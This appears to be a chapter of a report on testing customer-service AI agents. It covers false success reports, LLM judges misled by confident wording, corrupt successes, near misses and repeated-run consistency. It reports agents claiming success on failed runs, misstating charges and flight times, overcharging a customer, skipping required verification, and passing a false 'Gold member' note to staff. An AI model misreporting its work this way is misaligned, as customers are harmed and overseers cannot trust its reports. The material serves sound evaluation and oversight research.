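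*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench and measured how often an agent's claims disagreed with its tool calls. This happened in 1% of GPT-5's shop runs and 7% of its airline runs, and in 7% and 21% of Mistral-Large-3's. These figures include actions that the agent took without mentioning them, and a few conversations that the simulated customer ended too early. GPT-5 failed 21% of its shop runs, so very few of those failures can have involved a claim about an action it never took. If the models in Advani's study behave similarly, most of their false successes in the shop were wrong or incomplete actions that the models reported truthfully.

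Advani also looked for false success without relying on the agents' wording. In AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, some agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they stop. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success", so the problem is not just a product of the text patterns. The percentage is weak evidence about today's customer-service agents, because the models were old ones such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani left out agents that never report failure.

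### Why language-model judges did poorly

Companies often monitor agents with a judge, a second language model that classifies each conversation as a success or failure. Advani gave five judges a mix of false and true successes. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and its confidence in that verdict, and Advani converted these into a suspicion score, *s*.

The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half:

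AUROC = P(*s*_false > *s*_true) + ½ P(*s*_false = *s*_true).

Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the judge tends to rate the true successes as more suspicious. The table shows three of the six conditions.

| Judge | Whole conversation | Last message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
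| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 in any condition, and asking for a checklist or a turn-by-turn review did not help much. In the last column, the judge also received the list of actions that the task required. A short program could compare that list with the tool calls, so the judges had most of the evidence they needed but used it poorly.

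Advani's explanation is that confident wording misleads the judges. Three of them estimated the likelihood of failure as 0.27 to 0.36 points lower for runs that ended with completion phrases than for runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome. Four of the five judges also did better when Advani removed the last message, but only slightly, so wording can be only part of the explanation. Faulty answer keys also lower the judges' scores, because a judge that correctly accepts a good run loses credit if the key marks it as a failure.

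Tone affects human raters too. *GAUGE* (2026) compares satisfaction scores with verified task success for agents that the researchers deliberately weakened. One of these agents completed no tasks because its runs stopped partway through. A human panel still gave it 4.64 out of 7 for satisfaction, the highest score of any weakened agent, because each of its messages read as helpful.

### A detector that counts words

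A much simpler program did better than the judges. Advani's detector counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives rare ones more weight, and feeds the results to a standard classifier trained on labelled runs. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. When it flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. The best judge, flagging the same share, caught 13%, and 58% of its flags were right.

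These two results come from very different mixes of runs. Let *π* be the share of false successes in a sample, *r* the share of runs flagged, *R* the share of false successes caught, and *P* the share of flags that are right. Both *Rπ* and *Pr* give the share of runs that are correctly flagged, so

*π* = *Pr* / *R*.

This gives about 7% for the detector (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). If 45% of the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of the runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% looks worse than it is.

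The judge still does worse when the comparison uses the same share of false successes. Its figures imply that it flagged about 13% of the false successes and 7.6% of the true ones. In a sample with 7% false successes, it would therefore flag about 8% of all runs (0.07 × 0.13 + 0.93 × 0.076), and only about one flag in nine would be right. The different mixes raised the judge's precision much more than they lowered its catch rate.

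The detector's 72% is probably too high for new kinds of request. Its reported results at three flag rates imply an AUROC of at least about 0.91. Advani's detector reached 0.94 when the training and test data included different runs of the same tasks, but only 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. The 72% therefore seems to come from the test with shared tasks. The detector also transfers badly between domains. Versions trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's score to 0.79–0.83.

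Advani's labelling may also make false successes easier to detect, because every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a true success can be a polite refusal without one. To test for this, Advani trained a version without the last message. It still scored 0.924, so the rest of the run also contains useful signs. At best, though, the detector finds runs that resemble earlier false successes, and it does not check whether a refund was issued. It is suited to choosing which runs a person should read first, including in live service.

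### Newer judges

All five of Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models do much better on a different test. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares models' judgments with experts' verdicts on whether agents completed tasks on websites. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scores about 0.92 and a Claude Opus model about 0.93. This test is easier in one respect, because its failures include runs in which the agent visibly got stuck, whereas Advani's judges had to distinguish true successes from failures that sounded like successes.

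Other results from the autumn are less encouraging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had recent models judge program fixes from 35 coding agents, and used software tests to determine whether each fix worked. For the typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed fixes, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66%. The judges accepted more bad fixes from the stronger agents, so if a company upgrades its agent, its judge may miss a larger share of the remaining failures. These judges were given only the problem and the proposed fix, and a customer-service judge normally has more information.

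Li also tested judges on τ-bench. One judge ranked two agents in the opposite order from the benchmark, which had scored them nine points apart, because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignores. The judge may not have been wrong, since a check of the final state also misses broken procedures.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the most direct test for customer service, using 2,160 airline and shop runs from τ²-bench. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of runs, so a judge's consistency is no evidence that it is right. Two people also labelled 120 runs by hand and found 11 in which the agent made a write action that the policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, even when it had the policy or the complete transcript. A stronger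 judge passed 6. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

A rule with no language model also caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a write action and whether the agent made one. A live service couldn't use the rule as it stands, because the first answer comes from the answer key, which a live service doesn't have. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled booking B when the customer meant booking A, since the task called for a cancellation and the agent made one. Still, the result shows that a tester needs little evidence to catch a forbidden write, provided that a program makes the comparison.

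A program that applies fixed rules to server logs can catch safety violations that a judge misses even when it reads the same logs. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), judges that read only transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations. In a smaller comparison, a judge that also received the full server logs missed the same 12 violations as a judge with only the transcripts, and raised two false alarms. The fixed rules caught those 12 violations.

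*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for letting the judge query databases and files itself, since a judge that sees only text can't check the state the agent left behind. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long computer tasks, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect runs with tools, but other models did not always benefit. A judge with tools can also fail to run the query that matters. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent was supposed to analyse a company's salary records but made up 12 records instead. The judge queried the real table, found 240,124 current records, and rejected the work, but when it was given a misleading cue, it looked no further than the made-up table.

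Another approach is to measure the agent's internal activity. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose tasks often depended on files they could not obtain. A simple classifier, trained on the numbers the model computes while it works, recognised false completion reports with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for judges reading the text. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A company without this access can still tell the agent to report failures and limitations. On tasks that could not be completed as asked, that instruction lowered the rate of false reports from 73.6% to 33.1% for one model and from 57.9% to 37.7% for another.

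### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

False success concerns failed runs. Passing runs need their own check, because an agent can leave the right database behind after misleading the customer or ignoring the policy. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. They ran every τ-bench airline and shop task four times with each of three models, then had GPT-5 review the conversations with the policy and the answer key in hand. For each run it answered six yes-or-no questions:

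- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did the actions it claimed match its tool calls?
- Did it report data as the tools returned them?
- Did it respect what the customer asked for?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

The stricter grade is all-or-nothing, like the one in CRM-Agent-Bench. A run must pass τ-bench's ordinary grading and get a yes on all six questions. A corrupt success is a run that passes the ordinary grade but fails the stricter one. The table shows the share of all runs that passed under each grade, and the share of runs passing the ordinary grade that were corrupt successes.

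| Model | Shop: ordinary | Shop: stricter | Shop: corrupt | Airline: ordinary | Airline: stricter | Airline: corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the ordinary grade, which checks only final states, but lower under the stricter one. A company that used only the ordinary grade would have chosen Mistral-Large-3, even though it misreports data far more often.

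Judges' poor record is a reason to be wary of these numbers. But this judge had an easier job because it had the answer key, answered narrow questions, and had to point to the turn where something went wrong. The researchers also read all 131 airline runs it marked as corrupt and confirmed 124. They did not read the passing runs it cleared, so nobody knows how many violations it missed.

In many of the violations, the agent took the correct action but made a false statement about it. Kimi-K2-Thinking once rebooked a customer on the right flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. Mistral-Large-3 quoted a total of $282 when the tool results added up to $542. Other violations involve money more directly. In one passing run, Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer $209 when the customer had agreed to pay only $69, and the final database still matched the key.

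A flaw in the test can also cause a corrupt success. In one GPT-5 run, the agent rightly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed because the database had not changed, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

### The unverified Gold member

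In some passing runs, the agent says nothing false and does nothing forbidden, but it lacked the information to know that its action was allowed. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clinic's booking assistant. A patient asks for an appointment, gives a customer number, and adds, "I am a Gold member," which would qualify them for a discount. The assistant can look up the membership, but nearly every model they tried calculates the price without doing so.

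Suppose a visit costs $100, or $80 for Gold members.

| Patient's real status | Agent looks it up | Agent takes the patient's word |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Charges $80, passes | Charges $80, passes (near miss) |
| Regular | Charges $100, passes | Charges $80, fails |

If every simulated patient tells the truth, only the upper row occurs, and both agents get full marks. If 3% of real patients who claim Gold status do not have it, the agent that never checks will undercharge 30 of every 1,000 patients who claim it. That share could rise once people learn that false claims work. A tester can expose the problem by adding simulated patients who lie or misremember, or by checking directly whether the agent looked up each patient's status.

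Rabinovich and colleagues look for the lookup with software that turns a written policy into small programs called guards, one for each write tool. A guard for cancellations, for instance, opens the booking and tests whether the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The researchers use the guards after the run is over:

1. Find each write call in a run that ended correctly.
2. Run the guard for that call with the same inputs.
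3. Whenever the guard requests information, search the earlier tool results for it, whichever tool supplied it.
4. If it is not there, count a near miss.

The customer's statements do not count as a source. The evaluation covered six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. The share of runs with a write call that were near misses ranged from 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17.3% for GPT5-chat. The denominator includes runs that failed, so the share among successful runs with a write call is higher.

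The result is sensitive to how the search in step 3 works. For two of the models, one researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same cases. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex missed information in the runs and reported rates of 17% and 20%. That difference is larger than any difference between the six agents, so a tester should check the search code by hand before comparing models. The agents most often skipped checking a flight's status, which they could look up only with a tool the researchers had added to the benchmark. Part of the near-miss rate therefore reflects the researchers' choice of tools.

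Skipping a required call is a common fault in other tests too. *MANTRA* grades agents with fixed rules in six domains, and its 2026 failure analysis attributes 58% of failed checks to required tool calls that the agent never made.

An agent may look something up and still not use the answer. In one of GPT-5's corrupt successes in the study by Cao and colleagues, another customer claimed to be a Gold member, this time to get more compensation for a delayed flight. The agent opened her profile, which gave her membership as "regular", then handed the case to an employee with a note that began "Gold member". The run passed because the agent had read the profile and left the database unchanged, but the employee would have received a false claim that looked as if the agent had verified it.

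The near-miss check would not have caught this, because the agent had made the lookup and had not changed a booking. *HANDBOOK.md* describes the same fault in office work, where agents often run the check a rule requires and then act against its result. A tester therefore has to compare the retrieved value with what the agent did and wrote next, including in notes to employees.

### Why the two rates differ so much

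The rates of 27% to 78% for corrupt success and 8% to 17% for near misses have different denominators. Cao and colleagues divide by the runs that passed, while Rabinovich and colleagues divide by the runs that contain a write call, whether or not they passed. Both studies ran 50 airline tasks four times with each model, so their results are easy to convert to counts out of 200 runs per model.

| Airline runs out of 200 | GPT-5 models | Kimi models |
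|---|---|---|
| Corrupt successes, any of the six questions | 32 | 36 |
| Corrupt successes in which an action broke the policy | 13 | 14 |
| Near misses | 17 | 14 |

Put this way, corrupt successes are about two to three times as common as near misses. Most of the remaining gap exists because the studies count different things. The six questions cover misstated rules, wrong figures and unanswered questions, which a near-miss check does not. The studies' counts of actions that broke the policy are close.

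The close match is partly luck, because the two studies tested different versions of the GPT-5 and Kimi models, and only one used the corrected tasks. Their categories also differ, since an unauthorised offer of compensation breaks the policy but is not a near miss. The near-miss study does not include Mistral-Large-3, which had the highest corrupt-success rates.

Near-miss rates would rise if the check covered more of the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues leave out rules on getting the customer's confirmation and on what the agent may disclose. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or getting a confirmation, make up 67.4% of the airline policy and nearly all of the shop's. Under the current definition, an agent that always opened the right booking but never waited for the customer's confirmation would have a near-miss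 rate of zero.

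## Repeating each test to measure consistency

An agent's choices are partly random, so a single run of the Denver cancellation shows only what happened that time. Testers run each task several times to find out how much the outcome depends on chance.

### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Tests of programming agents more often report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs. Pass@k suits programming because programmers can request several versions of a fix, test them, and keep one that works. Pass^k is more useful for customer service because a company can't issue several refunds to a customer and then choose the correct one.

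Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Of these choices, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes, so

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

By the same reasoning, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the choices contain only failures, and

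pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose an agent handles the Denver cancellation correctly in four runs out of five. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 0.60. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.64, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. The error grows with *k*. For pass^4, the shortcut gives 0.41, while the proper estimate is 1/5, or 0.20. Five runs are too few to estimate pass^8, because *n* must be at least *k*.

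### Two agents that both average 80%

Two agents can have the same average success rate of 80% even if one is erratic, succeeding 80% of the time on every task, and the other is predictable, always solving the same four tasks in five and never solving the fifth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |

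A test with one run per task would probably not distinguish the erratic agent from the predictable one. With two runs per task, the erratic agent gets one success and one failure on about 32% of the tasks (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the predictable agent never does.

Both agents fail one customer in five, so the erratic agent's pass^8 of 17% doesn't mean that 83% of customers get bad service. The predictable agent always fails the same requests, perhaps every booking paid for with two cards. A few test runs expose the problem, and the company can send those bookings to employees while it looks for a fix. The erratic agent can fail on any kind of request, so the company can't tell which ones to send to employees.

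The predictable agent is therefore easier to deploy, as long as the company can recognise the requests it gets wrong before the agent acts. If that fifth of requests looks just like the rest, the company cannot route them elsewhere, and the agent will fail those customers however often they try. The company could make the erratic agent more reliable by having it work through each case three times on a copy of the database and going ahead only with a result that at least two attempts share. At least two attempts would reach the right result about 90% of the time. This triples the cost of each case and does not help the predictable agent.

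Real agents fall somewhere between these two. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the shop, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had failed the same tasks every time. The banking results for GPT-5.5 are similar. Its single-run success rate of 37.4% would imply a pass^4 of 2% if every task were equally hard for it, but the actual figure was 20.6%. Much of its success therefore comes from tasks it can do fairly dependably.

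### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured repeated runs on a larger scale. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors in the answer key, and the 165 questions in GAIA, which an assistant answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files.

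The protocol is to run every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied. Rounding differences in the hardware, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change which word the model chooses. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer's wording can also vary, so some of the inconsistency may not come from the agent. The researchers also warn that an agent in service may need a higher temperature to perform best, in which case their figures would overstate its consistency.

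They then disturbed the tests in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. Software around the tools introduced faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 0.2 per call. The researchers also changed the format of the tools and their results, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "reservation_id" became "reservationId". For each disturbance, the score is the agent's accuracy with the disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1.

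Their measure of outcome consistency uses only the undisturbed runs. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The erratic agent's true score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and the predictable agent's is 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

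Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4(*p* − *p*²), the measure is closely related to pass^k:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2).

For the erratic agent, that is 1 − 4 × (0.80 − 0.64) = 0.36 again.

A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs can easily agree by chance. If the true consistency is *x*, the average score from *n* runs is *x* + (1 − *x*)/*n*. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. Comparisons between two agents should therefore use the same number of runs for both.

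Older figures from the project are not comparable either. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, four outside readers found a mistake in the preprint's formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in two runs out of five or in four.

### How consistent the agents were

The 15 models on the dashboard range from 0.55 to 0.87 in outcome consistency, averaged over the two sets of tasks. The table gives airline results for seven of them. The Gemini rows come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the rest come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The GPT-5.2 row uses the standard setting, not the "xhigh" setting that scored 67.7% on the same tasks.

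| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Rephrased requests | Altered formats | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
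| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The fourth column is calculated from the published scores. All seven accuracies are multiples of 1/78, so they seem to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't, so each model's overall consistency score matches only one possible number of tasks with mixed results.

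Consistency should be reported with the success rate, because a model that fails every run is also consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it failed all three runs on at least 16 of the 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs.

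The agents' choice of tools varied less than the order in which they used them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.883 for using the same mix of tools from run to run and 0.815 for using them in the same order. A different order is sometimes harmless, but if the agent opens the booking record only after cancelling the booking, the check comes too late to prevent a mistaken cancellation.

### Rephrased requests, faults and wrong amounts

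Scores for rephrasing varied more between models than scores for faults or altered formats. Rabanser and colleagues report that most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, where few sequences of calls are valid, and that several lost much more on GAIA. One exception on the airline tasks was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest accuracy in the table but a rephrasing score of 0.84, meaning that its success rate fell from 82% to about 69%. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score is weak evidence that it handles rephrasing well, because it had few successes to lose and the cap at 1 hides any lucky gain.

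Most models scored close to 1 on faults. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures yet stumble over a change of wording. Part of the explanation may be that the agents saw few faults. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error, and the retries work with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees an error on only

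0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

of its calls, or about one in 48. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, about four in five runs with ten calls contained no visible fault.

The faults were also fairly safe, because when the pseudocode returns an error, it has not carried out the call, and an agent can try again. In a real payment system, a refund can go through even though the confirmation times out, and an agent that tries again pays the customer twice. A company testing an agent that moves money should include this fault and check whether the agent looks up the refund before repeating it.

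GPT-4o checked each airline run for wrong charges or refunds, changes the customer had not authorised, skipped identity checks, and policy exceptions the agent made under pressure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Newer models broke these rules much less often. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 93.6% of its runs, compared with 35.9% for Claude 3 Haiku.

These counts depend on GPT-4o, which is a weak judge. It did no better than chance when Advani asked it to pick out false successes, although for these counts it answered narrower questions and had to quote evidence from the run. For wrong amounts, a program can instead compare each charge or refund with the amount the policy requires.

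### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, tolerance of disturbances, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks. The reliability score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers infer that developers will have to work on reliability directly and can't expect it to follow from general ability.

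As long as agents are imperfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and predictable agents do. The researchers accept in an appendix that a perfect agent would have no separate reliability problem, since it would always be consistent and could express complete confidence without ever being wrong. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that harder tests keep replacing the ones that agents master.

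The consistency formula implies that an agent with an average success rate of *m* must have a true consistency of at least (2*m* − 1)². This minimum is only 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, where accuracy is a poor guide to consistency, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The researchers are therefore right that consistency needs its own measurement on the airline tasks, where the best models in the study succeed about 80% of the time. For an agent that succeeded 99% of the time, the objection would be sound as far as consistency is concerned, but the agent could still fail when customers phrase their requests in ways the test did not include.

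A stronger objection seems to be that consistency scores can barely change when an agent makes what most companies would call a large gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent can learn to do more tasks without scoring any higher. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for consistency, barely above GPT-5.2's 0.79, and had mixed results on five tasks instead of six. But the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so on only 12 or 13.

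Consistency can fall while an agent improves. An agent learning a kind of task often goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding, so its runs agree less. Whether reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on the definition of reliability. It does lag by the researchers' measures, but by pass^k, which gives no credit for failing consistently, the newer OpenAI model's reliability improved about as much as its accuracy.

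An average of 80% is still not good enough for an agent that acts alone. The researchers point out that an agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Published scores often come from small tests, and repeated runs can make a small test look bigger than it is. If an agent fails a task because it misunderstands the baggage rule, running that task 50 times gives 50 failures but still tests only one request. The margin of error has to reflect the number of tasks:

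1. Calculate the success rate for each task separately.
2. Find the standard deviation of these rates, *s*.
3. Divide *s* by the square root of the number of tasks, *T*, and multiply by 1.96.

The average success rate plus or minus the result is an approximate 95% interval. The approximation is poor when there are very few tasks or when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

For example, GPT-5.5's published airline results fit a pattern of 18 tasks with three successes, three with two, two with one, and three with none. The 26 tasks' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.354 (the other possible pattern gives the same value), so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.354 / √26 = 0.136. The interval around 79.5% runs from about 66% to 93%. Treating the 78 runs as independent would give 71% to 88%, which is too narrow.

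Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, but that is a difference of only two runs out of 78, too small to justify preferring either model. When two agents have attempted the same tasks, a tester can compare them more precisely by subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and applying the three steps to the differences.

More runs would hardly have helped. Let *B* be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much results vary within a task. With *n* runs per task,

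margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*n*) / *T*).

GPT-5.5's results give a *B* of about 0.10 and a *W* of about 0.06. With 26 tasks, the margin of error would be almost 14 points for three runs per task, and about 12 points even for unlimited runs. A tester who can do 300 runs of a similar agent could divide them as follows.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | ±4.6 points |
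| 100 | 3 | ±6.9 points |
| 60 | 5 | ±8.6 points |
| 30 | 10 | ±11.9 points |

The first row gives the best estimate of average success but doesn't measure consistency, which takes at least two runs per task. Good tasks are usually scarcer than runs, because somebody has to check every answer key against the policy. A reasonable plan is to prepare at least 100 tasks and run each five times, for a margin of about 7 points. A 3-point margin would take about 500 tasks. Measuring pass^8 takes at least eight runs per task, and it makes sense to use any further runs on requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

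Rephrased versions of a request count as further runs of the same task. Tasks made from a template by changing only the names and dates call for the same caution, since an agent that misreads one will probably misread them all. The interval covers only requests like those in the test, so if the tasks include few angry customers or complicated group bookings, it won't show how the agent handles them.

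Measuring rare mistakes requires far more cases. If an agent takes no confident wrong actions in *N* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. An agent that takes none in 100 different tasks could still have a rate of 3%, which would mean 300 wrong actions a month for an airline whose agent handles 10,000 cancellations a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 different cases with no such actions. Running 100 tasks 30 times each would not show this.

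## Calculating how errors accumulate over a series of tool calls

The Denver cancellation takes eight tool calls, and a banking task in τ³-Bench can take 33. An agent that nearly always gets a single call right can still fail often over a whole task, because it could make a mistake on any call. The usual way to estimate how often it will fail is to multiply the success rates of the individual calls and subtract the result from one.

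### Multiplying success rates

If a task has *N* necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(all right) = *p*ᴺ.

Eight calls at 98% give 0.98⁸, or 85%. The table shows how quickly the result falls with length.

| Each step right | 8 steps | 20 steps | 33 steps | Falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 18% | 14 steps |
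| 98% | 85% | 67% | 51% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task about ten times as long. To get all eight calls right in 99% of runs, an agent can make only about one error in 800 calls.

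The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, errors are independent, the error rate is constant, and the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a customer-service agent, and the calculation can overestimate or underestimate reliability depending on which ones are violated.

### Steps that don't matter and steps that nobody counted

In the Denver cancellation, call 4 opens the Boston booking. If the agent misreads its price, nothing follows from the mistake. Let *e*ᵢ be the probability of an error at step *i*, and *m*ᵢ the probability that such an error spoils the result. If errors are otherwise independent,

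P(good result) = (1 − *m*₁*e*₁) × (1 − *m*₂*e*₂) × … × (1 − *m*ₙ*e*ₙ).

With eight calls at 98% and half of all errors harmless, the result is 0.99⁸, or 92%, instead of 85%.

But the eight calls also leave out two necessary messages: the agent asks which flight the customer means, then asks the customer to confirm. Counting them gives ten steps and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. So the answer changes by ten percentage points depending on what counts as a step, even with the other assumptions unchanged.

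### Step error rates

There is a product that is always exact. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it with the step error rate λₜ, the probability that step *t* goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right:

P(all right) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N).

This is the method demographers use for life tables, with "still correct" in place of "still alive". It doesn't require errors to be independent across tool calls or the error rate to be constant. Suppose a tester runs the Denver cancellation 400 times and records the first error in each run.

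| Calls | Runs still right at the start | First errors | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: look up customer, bookings and flight | 400 | 8 | 2.0% (all five together) |
| 6: work out the refund | 392 | 12 | 3.1% |
| 7: cancel | 380 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 8: refund | 361 | 9 | 2.5% |

That leaves 352 perfect runs, or 88%, and multiplying the four success rates gives the same figure.

A common mistake is to use each step's overall error rate instead. Suppose every customer whose refund the agent miscalculated at call 6, or for whom it cancelled the wrong booking at call 7, also gets a wrong refund at call 8. Call 8 then goes wrong in 40 of the 400 runs, or 10%. Multiplying the overall success rates gives 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.9525 × 0.90, or 81%, which is too low because it counts 31 mistakes twice.

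The error rate at a step can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. If a customer writes "my Denver flight", the agent is much more likely to cancel the wrong booking when the customer has two Denver flights than when they have one. The λₜ in the formula is the average error rate at step t across all runs that are still correct, so the table remains correct for the mix of customers in the test but may not be for a different mix.

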